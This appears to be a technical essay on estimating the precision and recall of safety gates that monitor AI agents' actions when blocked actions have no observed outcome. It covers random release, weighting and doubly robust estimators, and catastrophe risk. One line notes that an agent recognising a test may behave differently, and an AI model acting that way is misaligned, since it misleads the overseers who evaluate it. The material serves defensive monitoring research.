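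If a gate always blocks some harmless kind of action, it is wrong every time, and its log never reveals the mistake. Online learning theory measures this with regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in some set, chosen with hindsight. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) proves that if no available choice ever reveals the loss from some option, every algorithm's worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T.

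They also give the example of a police officer who guards one of several places each day. Criminals run away if they see the officer, and a daily report lists the crimes that happened elsewhere. The officer can't tell whether anyone planned a crime at the guarded place, but can learn a great deal by moving around. A gate with a fixed threshold is like an officer who guards the same place every day.

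*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) shows that the best policy can even leave a mistaken belief uncorrected. In its model, a decision-maker accepts or rejects members of a uniform population with an unknown success rate, and sees outcomes only for those accepted. If future rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy accepts people until the evidence looks bad enough, then stops for good. A run of bad luck can therefore end the learning even if the true success rate is high enough to justify accepting people. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always accepts with some positive probability. With discounting, the stopping rule is also more lenient early on, when there is less evidence. By the same logic, an operator should release more of a new kind of action at first and less later.

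EXP4.AT, an algorithm from Raman and colleagues, shows what a learner can achieve with a small amount of exploration. Suppose an operator has N candidate monitors, each voting to allow or block every action. The algorithm gives them equal weights that sum to 1, then repeats four steps:

1. Add up the weights of the monitors that vote to allow the action, and call the total v.
2. Allow the action with probability p = (1 − η)v + η, where η is a small number. Even if every monitor votes to block, the action has a chance η of running.
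3. If the action runs, observe the outcome and give each monitor that voted wrongly a penalty of 1/p.
4. Multiply each monitor's weight by e^(−η × penalty), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

With η = √(ln N / 2T), the expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best monitor by at most 3√(T ln N). For ten monitors (N = 10) and a million actions (T = 1,000,000), η is about 0.1% and the bound is about 4,550 extra mistakes, or 0.46% of decisions. With a hundred million actions, the bound falls to about 0.05% of decisions.

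This guarantee is of little use to a safety gate because it counts every mistake equally. The gate in the running example makes 910 mistakes, 900 by blocking harmless actions and 10 by allowing harmful ones. Having no gate would produce only 110 mistakes, so by this measure the best monitor allows everything. Weighting mistakes by severity only partly helps. The analysis by Alon and colleagues allows any loss between 0 and 1, so a catastrophe could count as 1 and a needless block as 0.001. But the bound still grows roughly with √T, and each unit of it is then equivalent to one catastrophe.

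Two simple cases from Raman and colleagues show how much an easy problem in theory differs from an easy problem for an operator. In the first, every kind of action is harmless except one. The learner allows everything until something goes wrong, then blocks that kind forever, having made one mistake. In theory this is as easy as a problem can be, but the one mistake may be the catastrophe. In the second case, every kind is harmful except one. With full labels, a learner again needs only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it must keep allowing harmful actions to find the harmless kind, and the paper's bound is about 2,000 mistakes in a million decisions.

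Newer work improves the exploration but keeps this way of counting. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) shows that if a learner explores in short probes and ends each one as soon as it is no longer worthwhile, each probe adds at most one unit of loss and two switches compared with not probing. One unit is also the most loss that a single decision can cause, so one probe can still include a catastrophe. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which apple to try next, much as an operator could choose from a queue of blocked actions. If some rule in the learner's set of rules is always right, the number of mistakes may stay constant or grow only with the logarithm of the number of apples. For harder sets of rules, it still grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples, or in direct proportion to it.

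### What the releases cost

In the running example, releasing 5% of blocked actions at random lets through 5 harmful ones on average, with a 0.6% chance of letting through none. This gives only a rough estimate of how many blocked actions were harmful. The true number is 100, but the operator will infer 60 if three harmful actions happen to be released and 140 if seven are.

An operator might instead want to show that one kind of blocked action is safe enough to allow. If its harm rate is r, the chance of n harmless releases in a row is (1 − r)^n. For r = 1%, that chance falls below 5% at n = 299, so it takes about 300 releases, all harmless, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. At a 5% release rate, the gate would have to block about 6,000 such actions to yield 300 releases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless releases, and showing that it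 is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

Showing that the rate of harm is below a limit r takes roughly 3/r releases. If the true rate equals the limit, that many releases will cause three harms on average, however low the limit is. The test is unlikely to cause harm only if the true rate is far below the limit. With a limit of 1%, the test takes about 300 releases, which cause 0.003 harms on average if the true rate is 0.001%. So before starting, the operator needs good reason to think that the gate is wrong to block these actions.

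Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that paying such a price can be the ethical choice. One of their examples is ASPRE, a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. To update the score, a hospital would randomly choose some patients to receive ordinary care without it, and train the next version on their outcomes. If n of N patients are held out, the total cost is

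ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out patients. A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but improves the score for everyone else, so an intermediate size gives the lowest total cost. Under the paper's assumptions, the avoidable cost grows in proportion to N^(2/3) with a well-chosen holdout. It grows at least in proportion to N if the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whose care the score has already changed. With a thousand times as many patients, the avoidable cost rises a hundredfold in the first case and at least a thousandfold in the second.

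Patients in the holdout still see a doctor, but a released action may have no other safeguard. The argument also requires k₁ to be finite. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that where even one unprotected case is unacceptable, k₁ is effectively infinite and people must accept a worse score.

### The case against releasing possible catastrophes

An operator guarding against catastrophes may well be in that position. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

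1. Some of the actions that the gate blocks would do damage that nothing can repair.
2. The operator can't pick them out in advance.
3. If random release goes on for long enough, one of them will get through.
4. No improvement to the monitor is worth a catastrophe that the operator knowingly risked.
5. The operator should therefore not release blocked actions at random.

The first premise is true of any gate that prevents catastrophes at all. It also undermines most of the theory of exploration. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that a learner can recover from every mistake. They replace the sum of rewards with the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A system that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe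 throughout.

For actions that nobody has tried, the second premise can be literally true. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't see anything that tells them apart. Real operators usually know more than this agent. For instance, they can often tell that a command affects only a test server, so this premise is the easiest to dispute.

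Third, if one in every 1,000 blocked actions would be a catastrophe, releasing 5% of them at random will more likely than not cause at least one catastrophe by the time the gate has blocked 14,000 actions. A lower release rate delays this, and capping the total number of releases limits the risk, but both also limit what the operator learns.

The fourth premise is a value judgement, and for ordinary harms it is often wrong. The gate in the running example already misses 10 harms per million actions. If random release caused 5 harms but led to a monitor that missed only 2 per million, it would prevent more harms than it caused within the next million actions. A payments company can reason this way. This reasoning works less well for catastrophes, because the improvement is uncertain and one catastrophe may end the deployment before anyone benefits from the better monitor. The argument against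 random release therefore seems sound for blocked actions that might be catastrophic and that nobody can sort any further. It does not rule out random release for a gate that mostly stops lesser harms.

### Randomising something less dangerous

To reduce the risk, the operator could release only actions that someone can undo, such as changes to files with a recent backup. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which suggests that many actions would qualify, although the irreversible share is probably higher among blocked actions. But irreversible actions are the main reason for having the gate, and their propensity would stay at zero. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 blocked actions in the running example are reversible, and the operator estimates from the releases that about 30 of those are harmful. Any number of the other 400 could be harmful, so the gate's recall could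 be anywhere from 75% to 98%. The operator could also misjudge which actions are reversible, for example by relying on an untested backup that turns out not to work.

Releasing only actions near the threshold is an extreme version of Stripe's curve. It shows whether to move the threshold a little, and does only modest harm if the monitor ranks actions well. But it reveals nothing about high-scoring actions, so it would never correct the false alarms with the highest scores. The stricter threshold that Adam and colleagues tested has the same weakness. A borderline score reflects how likely serious harm is, not how bad it would be, so the release probability should also depend on the worst plausible damage.

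In a contained environment, with test accounts and no route to real customers or money, an operator could release every blocked action, but this would not show how the same actions would turn out in the real world. Leaking an invented customer record harms nobody, and an invented supplier never reacts to a message. Plaut and colleagues similarly object to training agents only in a laboratory, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in deployment that the laboratory did not contain. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Re-running a blocked action from a saved copy of the real environment gives a better estimate of its real outcome, but still an imperfect one.

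The gate could also send a random share of blocked actions to a human reviewer instead of running them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study the related case of an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable under ordinary conditions, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, then both the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's safety and the mentor's shrink towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also do useful work in an environment that never resets.

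The assumption about similar situations is hard to satisfy for a coding agent. Two commands may differ by one character, yet one deletes a test copy and the other deletes a production database. The assumption can still hold if the commands are represented in a way that places them far apart, but someone has to make sure the monitor's input includes the details that matter, such as which database is the production one.

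Random review also creates selective labels, because only the actions that the reviewer approves produce outcomes. Suppose a reviewer sees a random 50 of the 1,000 blocked actions, 45 harmless and 5 harmful, and approves 40 of the harmless ones. The log gains 40 harmless outcomes and 10 refusals with no outcome. An action's chance of running is now 5% multiplied by the reviewer's chance of approving it, and the operator knows only the 5%. The operator learns how often the reviewer disagrees with the gate, but must trust the reviewer's verdict on the 10 refusals to estimate how many harms the gate prevented.

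## Estimating the missing outcomes from logged probabilities

If the gate in the running example releases 5% of its 1,000 blocked actions at random, about 50 of them run, and on average 5 of those do serious harm. The operator then has outcomes for 999,000 ordinary approvals and 50 releases, but none for the 950 actions that stayed blocked. To find the gate's precision and recall, the operator has to estimate how many of the 1,000 would have done harm.

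An operator can weight the observed outcomes, predict the missing ones with a model, or use the observed outcomes to correct the predictions. All three methods work poorly when harm is rare.

### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

Inverse propensity weighting counts each observed outcome 1/p times, where p is the logged probability that the gate would let the action run. The estimated number of harmful actions among those blocked is

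H = Σ A · Y / p

The sum runs over all 1,000 actions, and A is 1 for a released action and 0 for one that stayed blocked. With p = 0.05, 5 harms among the released actions give an estimate of 100 harms overall. The estimate is right on average because each harmful action adds 1/p to the sum with probability p, and nothing otherwise. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces the method to a 1952 paper on sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

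Any single estimate may be far from 100. Each harmful action adds (1 − p)/p to the variance, which is 19 at a release rate p of 5%. With 100 harmful actions, the variance is 1,900 and the standard deviation is about 44. To halve the standard deviation, the operator would have to release about 17% of blocked actions, which would let through about 17 harmful ones instead of 5.

Precision and recall follow from H and the 10 harms that the gate missed:

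Precision = H / 1,000

Recall = H / (H + 10)

If H comes out one standard deviation too low, at 56, precision is 5.6% and recall is 85%. If H comes out one standard deviation too high, at 144, precision is 14.4% and recall is 94%. Recall changes proportionally less than precision because the gate missed so few harms.

The same weights can evaluate a new monitor before anyone deploys it. Suppose the monitor would block 800 of the million logged actions, including 4 of the 5 released harmful actions and 8 of the 10 harmful actions that the old gate missed. It would catch an estimated 4 × 20 + 8 = 88 of 110 harmful actions, a recall of 80%, with a precision of 88/800, or 11%. The 800 needs no weighting because the new monitor can score every logged action, whether or not the action ran.

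These estimates assume that the logged p is the probability the gate used, that the operator notices any harm a release causes, and that one release doesn't change the outcome of another action. They also require overlap. If the operator never releases the 400 irreversible actions from the earlier example, those actions add nothing to the sum. The formula then gives about 30, which is an estimate for the 600 reversible actions only.

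*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) handles this case more safely. Li tested several estimators on simulated business tasks, using logs that recorded the exact probabilities with which an agent chose among tools. When three tools could not be selected, Li reported the value of any policy that relied on them as not identified, meaning that no amount of such data could determine it.

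Li proves that two policies can still be compared definitively if they choose the same untested actions equally often, because the unknown outcomes cancel. An operator could therefore compare two gates that both block all 400 irreversible actions. But if the new gate would allow 50 of them, those 50 could cause anywhere from 0 to 50 extra harms.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Some of the error in plain weighting comes from the number of actions that happen to be released. If chance releases 60 actions with 6 harmful ones among them, plain weighting gives 120, although the harmful share is still 10%. The self-normalised estimator removes this error by dividing by the sum of the weights:

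H = 1,000 × (Σ A · Y / p) / (Σ A / p)

The 60 weights add up to 1,200, so the estimate is 1,000 × 120/1,200 = 100. It cannot exceed 1,000, whereas plain weighting would give 1,200 if all 60 releases were harmful. The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, but Swaminathan and Joachims prove in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows.

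In the running example, normalising reduces the standard deviation only from 44 to about 41, because most blocked actions are harmless. If 900 of the 1,000 blocked actions were harmful, it would reduce the standard deviation from 131 to 41, so normalising helps most when the gate is precise.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

The direct method uses no weights. The operator trains an outcome model m(x) on actions whose results are in the log, then adds up its predictions for all the blocked actions:

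H = Σ m(x)

If the predictions add up to 80, the estimate is 80. This estimate varies less from one random draw to the next because no single release counts 20 times, but it includes any systematic error in the model's predictions.

A gate makes such errors likely, because the model has to extrapolate to blocked actions from approved ones, of which only 10 in 999,000 were harmful. Adding the 50 releases to the training data helps, but only about 5 of them are harmful. Dudík and colleagues make the more general point that an outcome model may be accurate mostly for cases that don't matter to the policy under evaluation.

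### Correcting the predictions with the releases

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and adds a weighted correction for its errors on the released actions:

H = Σ m(x) + Σ A · (Y − m(x)) / p

Suppose the model predicts 80 harms in all, including 4 among the releases, but 5 harms occurred among the releases. The shortfall of 1 counts 20 times, so the estimate is 80 + 20 × 1 = 100.

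| Method | Estimate with 50 released, 5 harmful | Estimate with 60 released, 6 harmful | Precision with 60 released | Recall with 60 released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 100 | 120 | 12% | 92% |
| Self-normalised | 100 | 100 | 10% | 91% |
| Direct | 80 | 80 | 8% | 89% |
| Doubly robust | 100 | 104 | 10.4% | 91% |

The estimator gets its name because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the outcome model are correct. A gate that logs its own random draws has the correct probabilities, so a poor outcome model doesn't bias the result. It can still make the result noisier, because the variance depends on the squared prediction errors:

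Variance = Σ (Y − m(x))² · (1 − p) / p

A model that assigns every blocked action a 10% chance of harm gives a standard deviation of 41, the same as self-normalised weighting. A better model might pick out 160 actions with a 50% chance of harm and assign the rest about 2%, which would reduce the standard deviation to 34. A model that assigns every action a 90% chance would raise it to 118, far worse than using no model.

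The operator must also train the model on different releases from the ones used to correct it. A model that has memorised all 50 outcomes makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the model's total. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. If the data include 5 harmful releases and are split into five parts, each model would be trained on about 4 harmful releases.

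*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* tests the estimators on nine fully labelled data sets, hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome for each example. On the largest set, which has 20,000 examples, the typical error was 0.213 for the direct method, 0.049 for weighting and 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator. In a separate test on visits to an internet portal, the doubly robust estimator's error was on average 13.6% lower than that of weighting.

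The doubly robust estimator's advantage over the direct method is less certain. In Li's first set of experiments, the doubly robust estimator was the most accurate in all nine conditions. But the direct model had assumed each tool's standard fee, even for calls that the system refused for lack of permission, which cost nothing. After Li trained the direct model on the full result of each call, it was more accurate than the doubly robust estimator in the condition with linear models, with an average error of 0.014 against 0.027. When the environment changed after training, the doubly robust estimator was again much more accurate, at 0.023 against 0.095. An operator whose agent and customers keep changing is probably closer to the case where the environment changed.

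To evaluate a new monitor this way, the operator replaces each action's outcome with its corrected value, m(x) + A · (Y − m(x)) / p. The monitor's estimated recall is the sum of the corrected values for the actions it would block, divided by the sum for all actions. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) uses doubly robust estimates of precision, recall and calibration for risk scores in a similar setting, where the relevant outcome is visible only for people who received no intervention.

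### Training on weighted outcomes

The weights can also correct the monitor's training loss. If ℓ is the penalty for giving an action the score s(x) when its outcome is Y, the weighted loss over all N proposed actions is

L = (1/N) Σ (A / p) · ℓ(s(x), Y)

Each action is weighted by 1/p, so ordinary approvals (p = 1) have weight 1 and releases (p = 0.05) have weight 20. Averaged over many random draws, the weighted loss equals the loss that the operator would compute with every outcome visible. But in any one draw, 5 released actions account for 100 of the 110 units of harmful weight. A flexible model can memorise those five, and raising their weight doesn't teach it what other dangerous actions look like.

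Another option is to train on the doubly robust corrected values. If the outcome model gives every blocked action a 10% chance of harm, a released harmful action gets a label of 18.1, a released harmless one gets −1.9, and an action that stayed blocked gets 0.1. With 5 harmful and 45 harmless releases, the labels average exactly 0.1. These labels work with squared-error regression, which Li used in one experiment. They are dangerous with the logarithmic loss common in classification, because the loss on an example labelled −1.9 falls without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero.

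Training on corrected values clearly beat training on weighted outcomes in the experiments by Dudík and colleagues. For one classifier on a data set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 64% to 9%. Li also found an advantage over plain weighting in the standard noisy condition, with an average utility of 0.503 against 0.477. But training directly on the observed outcomes did slightly better, at 0.512, so the best estimator for testing a monitor isn't necessarily the best one for training it.

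Another failure can occur if the operator trains the gate's decisions instead of the monitor's scores. A weighted estimate of a new gate's losses uses only the records where the new gate's decision matches the logged one. Of the 1,000 blocked actions, 50 were released. A gate that would block those 50 and allow the other 950 matches no record, so its estimated loss is zero. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. They recommend checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0 here. Their training method uses the self-normalised estimator and consistently outperformed training with plain weights in their tests.

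### When harm is rare

If only 5 of the 1,000 blocked actions were harmful, a 5% release would include none of them 77% of the time, and the weighted estimate of harmful blocked actions would be zero. About 20% of the time it would include one, and the estimate would be 20. The estimates would still average 5 in the long run, but each one would be either 0 or at least 20. If the gate also missed 10 harmful actions, its true recall would be 33%, but the estimated recall would usually be 0% and otherwise at least 67%.

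The usual standard error computed from 50 harmless releases is zero, so a report that relied on it would estimate zero harmful actions with no uncertainty. But at 95% confidence, 50 harmless releases are consistent with as many as 58 harmful actions among the 1,000.

An outcome model seldom makes the estimate reliable. Suppose the model predicts 8 harms across all actions, including 0.4 among the released ones, and each release has a weight of 20. If no released action causes harm, the doubly robust estimate is 8 − 20 × 0.4 = 0. If the model instead predicted all 8 harms among the blocked actions, the estimate would be 8, but no observed outcome would support it.

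Medical researchers face a similar problem when few patients with a negative test have a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Using only the biopsied patients, the scan appears to detect 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Weighting each group up to its full size gives an estimated 67 detected cases and 50 missed ones, which lowers the figure to 57%. But one more or one fewer case among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would change it to 53% or 63%.

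### Large weights and clipping

Of the 500 borderline actions, 10 are harmful, and of the 500 high-scoring ones, 90 are. The sliding scale described earlier releases 9% of the borderline actions and 1% of the high-scoring ones. It lets fewer harmful actions through than a flat 5% release, but raises the standard deviation of the plain estimate from 44 to 95.

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted records would be about as informative:

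ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Fifty releases with a weight of 20 each have an effective sample size of 50. On the sliding scale, 45 releases have a weight of 11 and 5 have a weight of 100, so the effective sample size is 18. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the sample. The gate's operator should calculate it from the releases alone. Across the whole log, it would be about 95% of the records, because 999,000 approvals have a weight of 1, and this would hide the small effective sample size among the releases.

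Clipping limits every weight to a maximum. With a cap of 50 on the sliding scale, the standard deviation falls from 95 to 48, but the average estimate falls from 100 to 55. Although the typical total error is smaller, the estimate understates the danger, and the whole shortfall comes from the actions the monitor scored highest. A clipped estimate can therefore make a useful gate look as if it mostly blocks harmless actions.

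Clipping distorts the estimate less when few weights reach the cap. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) also used a cap of 50 and reports a clipping rate of at most 0.29%. For training, *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) proposes also penalising the variance of the clipped estimate, which favours policies close to the one that produced the log.

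### Wrong or outdated probabilities

Suppose an engineer raises the release rate to 10%, but the log still records 5%. The gate now releases about 100 actions, 10 of them harmful. Plain weighting counts each harm 20 times and gives 200. The self-normalised estimate is still 100, because every weight is wrong by the same factor. The doubly robust estimate is 80 + 20 × (10 − 8) = 120.

Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimator comes from the product of the errors in the outcome model and the weights, so the bias is small if either error is small. Here the outcome model is 20 harms too low and the weights are 100% too high, so the estimate is too high by 100% of 20, or 20 harms.

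Normalising protects less if only some probabilities are wrong. If the release rate doubles only for the 500 high-scoring actions, the self-normalised estimate averages about 127, because the log contains too many of the most dangerous actions.

The number of releases is a simple check. At a true rate of 5%, the gate should release about 50 of 1,000 actions, give or take 7, so 60 is unremarkable and 100 is a clear sign of an error. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) recommends similar sanity checks for advertising logs. An operator should run the checks separately for each tool and monitor version, because the total can look normal when the rate is too high for one and too low for another.

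### Long sequences of actions

The examples so far treat each action as a separate event. If the outcome belongs to a whole run, the weight of that run is a product:

w = Π (probability of the decision under the new policy) / (probability under the logged policy)

If only the gate changes, the agent's probabilities cancel, and ordinary approvals contribute a factor of 1. Each release that the new gate would allow contributes a factor of 20. If a harmful plan includes three blocked steps and the gate makes a separate draw for each, all three get through in one run out of 8,000 on average, and that run has a weight of 8,000.

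The problem is much worse if the agent changes too. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that small changes in the probability of each token, the unit of text a language model produces, can multiply into weights so uneven that a few samples dominate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the resulting exponential growth in data requirements the "curse of horizon".

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for agents on question-answering, shopping and other simulated tasks. The weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Each method was scored on how well its ranking of the agents matched their real performance, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Plain weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15. Self-normalised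 weighting averaged 0.48, but a single run dominated its estimates, and the paper attributes its apparent successes to numerical accidents. These methods even had access to the old model's probabilities, which commercial interfaces often don't provide (*OTROPE*, 2026).

One alternative is to weight situations instead of whole runs. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026), the weight is how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes a given action, divided by how often that combination occurred in the log. This avoids the long product, but it requires a description of the situation that captures everything relevant from earlier in the run. It also can't supply outcomes for combinations that the old policy never produces, however many more runs are logged. Li and colleagues therefore use a limited number of test runs on the combinations that the log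 covers worst.

Another option is to estimate the effect of one decision at a time. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly sent half of an agent's proposed tool calls to a stronger model for review. They used a doubly robust estimator to measure how each review affected the final result while later reviews remained random. Because this method weights only one decision at a time, the weight is only 2, even in a long run. On a benchmark of phone tasks, reviewing calls to a tool that constructs timestamps raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For rarely used tools, the intervals were too wide to show whether review helped or hurt.

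A gate's operator could similarly estimate what happens when one blocked action runs and the gate treats the rest of the run as usual. The weight would then be 20 instead of 8,000. This estimate doesn't show what would happen if the operator permanently loosened the gate. To evaluate rules that apply throughout a run, Sawarni and colleagues needed an additional model of how the effect of review varies. They checked the model by running nine such rules on customer-service tasks, and the measured gain fell within its 95% interval for eight of them.

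### A payments team without a control group

Many logs contain no random releases. Zhao and colleagues note that established weighting methods use randomised logging, which their own agent logs lack. In *Virtual Control Group*, a paper on financial fraud at Meta, Tocker (2022) tried to estimate, without random releases, what share of blocked transactions were false positives. Regulation or product constraints often rule out releasing a sample of blocked transactions, and manual review is noisy and takes staff time.

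Tocker compared several methods that learn only from allowed transactions. One, like the direct method, fits a fraud model to those transactions and averages the model's predictions for the blocked ones. Another, outcome matching, uses the model to find the allowed transactions closest in predicted risk to each blocked one, then averages their real outcomes. No logged probabilities are available here, so inverse propensity weighting relies on a fitted model of which transactions the policy blocks.

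In simulations with 10,000 transactions and a correct fraud model, the average error in the estimated fraud rate was 1.7 percentage points for the direct method, 2.1 for matching with ten neighbours and 10.7 for weighting. The 95% intervals for weighting contained the true value only 24% of the time. The simulated policy had a hard cutoff, so the true chance of allowing a blocked transaction was zero. A fitted model replaces that zero with a small positive number. This gives very large weights to allowed transactions just below the cutoff but provides no information about transactions far above it.

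The direct method also did worse when the fraud model had the wrong form. Its average error rose to 3.6 points, and its intervals contained the true value 72% of the time. Ten times as much data reduced the error only to 2.9 points.

Tocker then used a public data set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and repeatedly built mock policies, each blocking the 100 highest-scoring transactions in half of the data. The average error was 3.3 points for matching with ten neighbours, 5.1 for the direct method and 8.8 for weighting. These errors may be acceptable for tracking fraud, but Tocker published no results from Meta's own blocked transactions. For several methods, the published root mean square error is also smaller than the average absolute error, which is impossible, so at least one of those columns is wrong.

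Matching and prediction worked fairly well in these tests because allowed transactions happened to be a reasonable guide to blocked ones. A log with a hard cutoff doesn't contain the data needed to check whether that is true. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) makes the same point about surveys, where the observed answers alone generally give no robust estimate of the average among people who didn't respond.

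## Corrections when nothing was released at random

Suppose the gate in the running example has always used a fixed threshold and has never released a blocked action. Its log contains 10 harms among 999,000 allowed actions and no outcomes for the 1,000 blocked ones. The operator can still draw some conclusions, but most depend on an assumption that the operator cannot confirm from the log.

### What the log shows without any assumption

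The number of harmful actions among the blocked ones, H, must lie between 0 and 1,000. This limits every other measure:

| Measure | If H = 0 | If H = 1,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that would occur without the gate | 10 | 1,010 | 110 |
| Recall | 0% | 99% | 91% |
| Precision | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0% | 0.09% |

Economists call such ranges worst-case bounds and often credit the approach to Manski, who published on it in 1989. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow them, so recall could still be anywhere from 0% to 99% after ten million actions. The range for the false-alarm rate is narrow from the start because the gate blocks so few actions. The operator can therefore be sure that the gate rarely interferes with harmless work, but can't tell whether it has ever prevented any harm.

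Some comparisons between gates are also certain, because outcomes that both gates hide cancel out, as in Li's comparison of policies. Suppose a new gate would block the same 1,000 actions plus 3 of the 10 harmful ones the old gate let through. Its recall could be anywhere from 30% to 99.3%, but it would catch three more harmful actions than the old gate whatever H is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* applies this reasoning to accuracy and fairness. When the data show that an existing algorithm can't be on the frontier of best trade-offs, the paper constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

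### Assuming that similar actions turn out alike

To narrow the range for recall, analysts most often assume that labels are missing at random given the logged features. The operator can then estimate each blocked action's probability of harm from the harm rate among similar allowed actions.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied bail decisions in New York City and filled in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants using the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. By these estimates, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

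Judges also see things that the file leaves out, such as a defendant's demeanour, which could violate the assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore trained a second algorithm to predict each judge's decision from the file alone. Releasing defendants in the order of that prediction worked better than the judges' real decisions. The other influences on the judges therefore seem to have been mostly noise, which makes the assumption more believable for bail.

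The assumption that matched blocked and allowed actions are equally likely to be harmful is much less believable for a gate, because the monitor's score carries information about harm. If the operator matches actions on everything the monitor saw, including the score, no blocked action has an allowed match. If the operator leaves out the score, matches exist, but the blocked actions are the ones the monitor rated as worse. In the extreme case, the operator ignores all features and assigns every blocked action the average harm rate of allowed actions, 10 in 999,000. The operator would then estimate 0.01 harmful actions among the 1,000 blocked instead of the true 100, and a recall of 0.1% instead of the true 91%.

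A milder assumption is that the harm rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose 1,000 of the allowed actions scored just below the threshold, and 5 of them did harm. Then at least 5 of the 1,000 blocked actions would have done harm too, so recall is at least 33%. The assumption fails if the monitor gives its highest scores to something harmless, such as test scripts full of delete commands.

Selection models try to account for reasons that never reached the log. In the standard version, which the economist Heckman published in 1979, one equation predicts whether a case gets through and another predicts its outcome. Each has an unrecorded part, and the model assumes that the two parts follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Among cases that got through, the unrecorded part of the outcome is then shifted by

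ρ · φ(z) / Φ(z)

standard deviations, where Φ(z) is the chance of getting through and φ is the height of the normal curve at z. If a human reviewer approves half of a certain kind of request and ρ is 0.5, the approved requests are on average 0.4 standard deviations safer than their records suggest, and the refused ones are 0.4 less safe. The analyst adds this shift to the outcome equation.

To estimate ρ, the analyst needs a variable that affects approval but not harm, such as which reviewer was on duty. Without one, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption of a normal distribution. If the gate is fixed and the log is complete, there are no unrecorded reasons for approval, so the correction has nothing to adjust for. The model's estimate for blocked actions is then only an extrapolation of its outcome equation past the threshold.

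### Corrections from medicine

Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for diagnostic tests that doctors verify in only some patients. Within each group of test results, it assumes that the unverified patients have the disease as often as the verified ones. For a monitor, this gives

Recall = F · f / (F · f + U · u)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged actions, and f and u are the harm rates among those with known outcomes. The earlier calculation for 500 patients with scans, which lowered the apparent detection rate from 91% to 57%, has the same form.

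With a fixed gate, no flagged action has an outcome, so f is undefined. If people sometimes overrule the gate, f can be estimated, but the estimate tends to be too low because reviewers overrule the blocks that look like mistakes. Suppose reviewers overrule 40 of the 1,000 blocks, and one of those 40 actions does harm. Then f is 2.5%, the estimated number of harmful blocked actions is 25, and the estimated recall is 71%. If 99 of the other 960 actions were harmful, the true recall is 91%. Collecting more overrides of the same kind would repeat the error.

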